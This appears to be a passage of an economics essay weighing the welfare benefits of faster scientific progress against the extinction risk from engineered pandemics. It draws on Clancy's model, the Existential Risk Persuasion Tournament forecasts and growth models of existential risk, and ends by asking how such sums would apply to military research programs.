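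He illustrates the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils begins. An extra year of peril adds a chance *d* that the child dies, in which case the grandchild never lives, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The grandchild's life improves by about 0.125% from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The gain equals the loss when 2*d* = 0.386%, so *d* is about 0.19%.

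The full model covers everyone and uses these inputs:

| Input | Clancy's value |
|---|---|
| Income lost for good through a one-year pause | 0.25% |
| Share of gains in life expectancy that come from science | 56% |
| Time before a discovery benefits the average person | 74 years |
| Time before the perils begin | 15 years |
| Chance each year that the world changes beyond prediction | 2% |

The 74 years consist of 20 for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world. An engineered virus would spread in weeks, so in this model the harm from a discovery can arrive decades before most of the benefit. The 2% covers events such as AI transforming the economy, after which Clancy thinks past trends would no longer be a guide. In the model, the time of perils lasts until such an event.

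The May 2024 version of the report finds that, if extinction is impossible, the benefits of science outweigh its harms unless the time of perils raises everyone's annual chance of dying by more than about 0.15 percentage points. Under the more realistic assumption that health gains shrink as people approach the age of 120, the threshold is 0.13 points. Clancy had earlier put the threshold at 0.2 to 0.5 points. In a population of 8 billion, 0.15 points means about 12 million extra deaths a year, somewhat more than the roughly 10 million that COVID-19 caused in 2021.

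Clancy also estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This estimate is much less reliable than the break-even point. The simpler version of the model gives 331 times as much good, because in that version a one-year pause in science slows population growth forever.

### The forecasts behind the danger

Clancy bases the size of the danger on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group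 and later in mixed groups, and could revise their numbers after each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to be resolved by 2024 or 2030, and for predicting other participants' answers.

These were the median forecasts, at the end of the debates, that a pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
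|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Other pathogen, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

To turn these forecasts into yearly risks, Clancy adjusted for the possibility that some people gave a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 only because they expected AI to transform the world first. He also assumed how many people each pandemic would kill, for example an average of 2% of humanity in those that kill between 1% and 10%. He estimates that the extra chance of death each year in the time of perils is 0.0021% (about 170,000 deaths) using the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0385% (about 3.1 million deaths) using the experts'. Both tolls are far below 12 million, so on either forecast the benefits of science outweigh its harms if the risk of extinction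 is set aside.

The two groups disagree most about extinction. Clancy derives a yearly risk of 0.00016% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.02286% from the experts', about 140 times as high. The two groups' forecasts of a large engineered pandemic by 2100 differ by a factor of only 2.6. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst pandemic could get, and people have no experience of that to learn from. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so the expert figure could change a lot if a few of them changed their minds.

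### How the answer changes sign

Extinction would also destroy whatever future humanity would otherwise have had. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of present world welfare, meaning the welfare of everyone alive today over one year. Leaving out a correction of about 1%, the sum is:

*Net value of a year of science = benefits − (yearly extinction risk × value of the future)*

Using the experts' forecasts, the more realistic version of the model estimates the benefits of a year of science at about 0.0215 years of world welfare, or eight days. If the future is worth 50 years, the harm is 0.0002286 × 50 = 0.0114 years, and the benefits exceed it by about four days. If the future is worth 500 years, the harm is 0.114 years, which exceeds the benefits by 34 days.

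On the superforecasters' forecasts, the benefits are about 0.030 years, or 11 days, since more people survive to enjoy them. The same sum gives:

| Value of the future | Net value on superforecasters' risk | Net value on experts' risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | +11 days | +4 days |
| 500 years | +11 days | −34 days |
| 5,000 years | +8 days | −1.1 years |
| 50,000 years | −18 days | −11 years |

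The sign changes at about 95 years for someone who trusts the experts and about 19,000 years for someone who trusts the superforecasters. In the simpler version of the model, these figures rise to 472 years and about 91,000 years.

The experts' figures favour a pause if the future is worth more than 95 present years, which is a low threshold. In Clancy's model, a year in which 8 billion people are ten times as rich as today counts as about 2.2 present years, so 44 such years would be enough. The future can also be valued by discounting, which counts each year's welfare slightly less than the last. A future like the present, with incomes growing by 1% a year, is worth 95 years at a discount rate of 1.4%. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis went as low as 1.1%, a rate that favours a pause on the experts' figures. The rate would have to be about 0.05% to favour a pause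 on the superforecasters' figures.

Some people don't discount future welfare at all. Clancy points out that for them, even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth a million years of present welfare. In that case, the tiny risk that superforecasters estimate is also too high to accept.

A small increase in extinction risk could cancel the benefits of faster progress, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Clancy (2026), in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, values a one-off 5% boost to a year of American progress at $1.2 trillion, counting only income and health. He values a year of life at $282,000, the low end of the range that the US health department uses. If Americans have 40 years left on average, the lives of all 340 million are worth about $3,800 trillion. An extra extinction risk of about 1 in 3,200 would therefore cancel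 the $1.2 trillion gain.

### Whose forecasts to trust

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right, partly because the people who best predicted what others would say, and so presumably understood both sides, tended to expect less risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at these predictions put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%.

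Clancy also suspects that some participants are generally pessimistic, and that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that asteroids, volcanoes or similar natural events would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third least worried gave 0.01%, though AI has nothing to do with asteroids. His explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if optimists underrated every kind of disaster.

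The tournament's results have since weakened the case for giving superforecasters extra trust. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The median forecasts did much better, but didn't clearly beat a rule that extends the current trend.

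Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting much cheaper clean hydrogen than anyone has produced.

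The mistake about AI matters for biology because one of Clancy's main fears is that AI will teach people laboratory skills, the lack of which has so far kept most terrorists from making germ weapons. Someone who underrated AI in 2022 may have underrated that danger too. But accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how much long-run risk a person expected, so the results are no reason to prefer the experts' extinction figure either. Clancy's 75% now looks too confident, and a figure closer to 50% seems fairer.

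### Too late to pause, or fast enough to escape

A pause in biological research helps only if it delays the danger. Scientists may already have published everything a terrorist would need, leaving only the need for an AI good enough to explain it. Clancy calls this being "too late". A year's pause would then deprive people of a year of medical progress without making them any safer, however deadly the viruses were and however much the future was worth.

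He tests this with the simpler version of the model, using the experts' forecasts and assuming that the perils begin immediately. If a pause could still delay them by a year, a dollar spent on science does 227 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. If it is too late to delay them, the figure rises to 305, because the calculation no longer counts the danger against science.

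Science might also end the danger by producing defences. Researchers can respond quickly to a crisis: after May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers concerned COVID-19. The tournament's experts seem to expect something like this, since their forecasts imply that the yearly chance of a large engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41% before 2050 to 0.13% by 2100. If faster science brings forward both the beginning and the end of the time of perils, it needn't make that period longer.

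Clancy combines these possibilities into one figure:

*25% (the experts are right) × 50% (it isn't too late) × 50% (science can't hurry to safety) ≈ 6%*

He concludes that there is only about a 6% chance of living in a world where faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. But multiplying several middling probabilities almost always gives a small number, and modest changes to each one can change the result a lot. Using 50%, 70% and 70% gives about 25%. The calculation also doesn't allow for a danger worse than the experts expect. And hurrying helps only if the danger builds up over time. If it comes all at once, say when someone first releases a particular virus, faster science just brings the same risk forward.

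Even 6% could decide the matter. If the future is worth 5,000 years of present welfare, science reduces welfare by about 1.1 years in those 6% of cases, or about 26 days when averaged over all cases. In the other 94% it adds at most 11 days, which averages to at most about 10 days over all cases, leaving aside any chance that it prevents extinction. On these numbers, a pause is better. If the future is worth 500 years, the average loss is only two days, and continuing science is clearly better.

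Clancy accepts that large losses in a few cases could dominate the total, but he declines to do this last calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends treating faster science and safer science as two separate goals. That is reasonable for a foundation that can pay for both, but a legislature deciding whether to fund one risky program can't separate them.

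### Growth that pays for safety

In Clancy's main model, people don't become more careful as they get richer, but they do in a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones. Each new discovery in Jones's model has some chance of killing everyone. As people grow richer, they gain less from each additional purchase and value survival more, so they shift research towards safety and accept slower growth. Clancy notes that health has in fact taken a rising share of both research and total spending.

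Leopold Aschenbrenner developed the idea further in *Existential risk and growth* (2020), finding that existential risk could rise and then fall as societies get richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Humanity might now be near the peak of the curve, with enough technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth to spend heavily on safety. If so, faster growth would increase the danger at first but reduce it in the long run.

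Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the clearest version. They add up the risk in every future year and call the total *X*:

*Chance of surviving = e^(−X)*

If progress stopped today and existential risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years would be under 1%. Stopping is therefore safe only if existing technology poses no existential risk, and that technology includes nuclear weapons. Survival over the very long run requires the yearly risk to keep falling towards zero.

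In their example, the risk is 0.1% a year now and grows by 2% a year for about another 25 years, after which people spend enough on safety to bring it down. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip those years' risk, about 1.1% in total, and its chance of survival would rise to about 65.7%. This small gain depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value too slowly, people never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances.

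This is close to bokov's worry in 2013 that a recession would slow the work that keeps humanity safe. The commenter who answered him feared breakthroughs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the danger of discovering something new separately, as transition risk. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, making it sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never making it would lower the total. If making many discoveries at once is more dangerous than making them one at a time, faster growth adds risk.

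A December 2025 version of the paper weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate of growth may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that the safest rate "may easily be high".

In their models, one sensible planner makes decisions for the whole world. Carl Shulman objected that this assumes away nearly all of the problem, in remarks a commenter quoted under leopold's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post where Aschenbrenner shared an early draft. A sensible world planner would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no nuclear weapons. Real governments build them because they fear being conquered, and that fear doesn't fade as they get richer. *The Economics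 of p(doom)* (2025), a later growth model that includes AI, likewise warns that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology, so speeding up the technology can eliminate the chance of survival.

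Shulman's objection is especially strong for national security programs. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since the 1980s, but most of the reduction came after the Cold War ended, when the two main rivals had less to fear from each other. The growth models are much more convincing about ordinary hazards such as unsafe factories, where voters face the danger and can demand protection.

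The link between wealth and safety may also be weak in other ways. The philosopher David Thorstad considers the 2020 model the best argument that the time of perils will end, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger. If the worst risks come from new technology instead, spending less on consumption may not reduce them much. The 2024 version ties risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection.

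### From science in general to military programs

Clancy's model can't settle the 2013 argument, because it covers all of science without separating out government research. It also leaves out the dangers of AI, the largest existential risk by Ord's estimates, on the grounds that large companies outside academic science make most of the progress.

AI still affects the result through the 2% yearly chance that the world changes beyond prediction, most of which comes from AI. At 2% a year, there is a 22% chance that the world is still predictable in 74 years, when the benefits of today's science reach the average person. At 5% a year, that chance falls to about 2%. The danger is due in only 15 years, so the higher rate reduces its weight in the calculation much less. In Clancy's model, faster AI progress than he assumed would therefore strengthen the case for a pause, unless it is already too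 late for one.

Treating science as a whole also ignores governments' ability to speed up some research and slow down the rest. We can use Clancy's numbers for a rough estimate of how protective a mixture of research would have to be to lower extinction risk. His time of perils lasts 50 years on average. Bringing it forward by a year adds one year's extinction risk, while cutting the risk in every year by 2% removes 50 × 2%, or one year's worth. Research that brings everything forward by a year therefore lowers extinction risk if it also cuts each year's risk by more than 2%. Clancy guesses that average science would cut it by 0.26%, so the mixture would have to be about eight times as protective as average.

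An analyst applying Clancy's calculation to national security programs would have to count different benefits. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that defence research raises productivity in the long run, so most of the income gains would disappear. The analyst would instead have to include the value of deterring or winning wars, which is much harder to estimate.

The pause would also have to change, because Clancy models a pause in science everywhere, while a government can stop only its own program. The resulting delay depends on how easily others could replace the work and on whether rivals slow down or speed up in response. Stopping research also leaves existing weapons in place. In the comments under leopold's post, Trammell guessed that most of the present risk comes from things like nuclear stockpiles, so halting growth might lower it from, say, 1% a century to 0.8%.

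An example with invented numbers shows how such a sum might work. A military program brings a new weapon forward by three months, after allowing for what rivals would have done. The weapon adds as much extinction risk each year as the experts expect from engineered viruses, and the future is worth 500 years of present welfare. Each year of earlier arrival then loses an expected 0.114 years of world welfare, so three months loses about ten days. A war that killed 5% of humanity, with victims losing an average of 40 years of life, would destroy two years of world welfare. To break even, the program would have to lower the chance of such a war by about 1.4 percentage points. A general might claim that a new missile defence system would do this, but would find it hard to claim the same of a deadlier virus.

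Nobody has published forecasts that would supply these numbers for a real program. Forecasters with security clearances could provide some by estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe if a named program goes ahead and if the government cancels it. Both estimates would have to account for the likely reaction of rivals.

Several teams of biologists could test the "too late" question more directly by trying to build a harmless virus that is as hard to make as a dangerous one, using only published papers, ordinary suppliers and the best available AI. If most of them succeeded, people who want to slow biology should accept that a pause would gain very little, and work on vaccines and detection instead. If every team failed because the same step had not been discovered, people who want faster science should accept that holding back research on that step could delay the danger.
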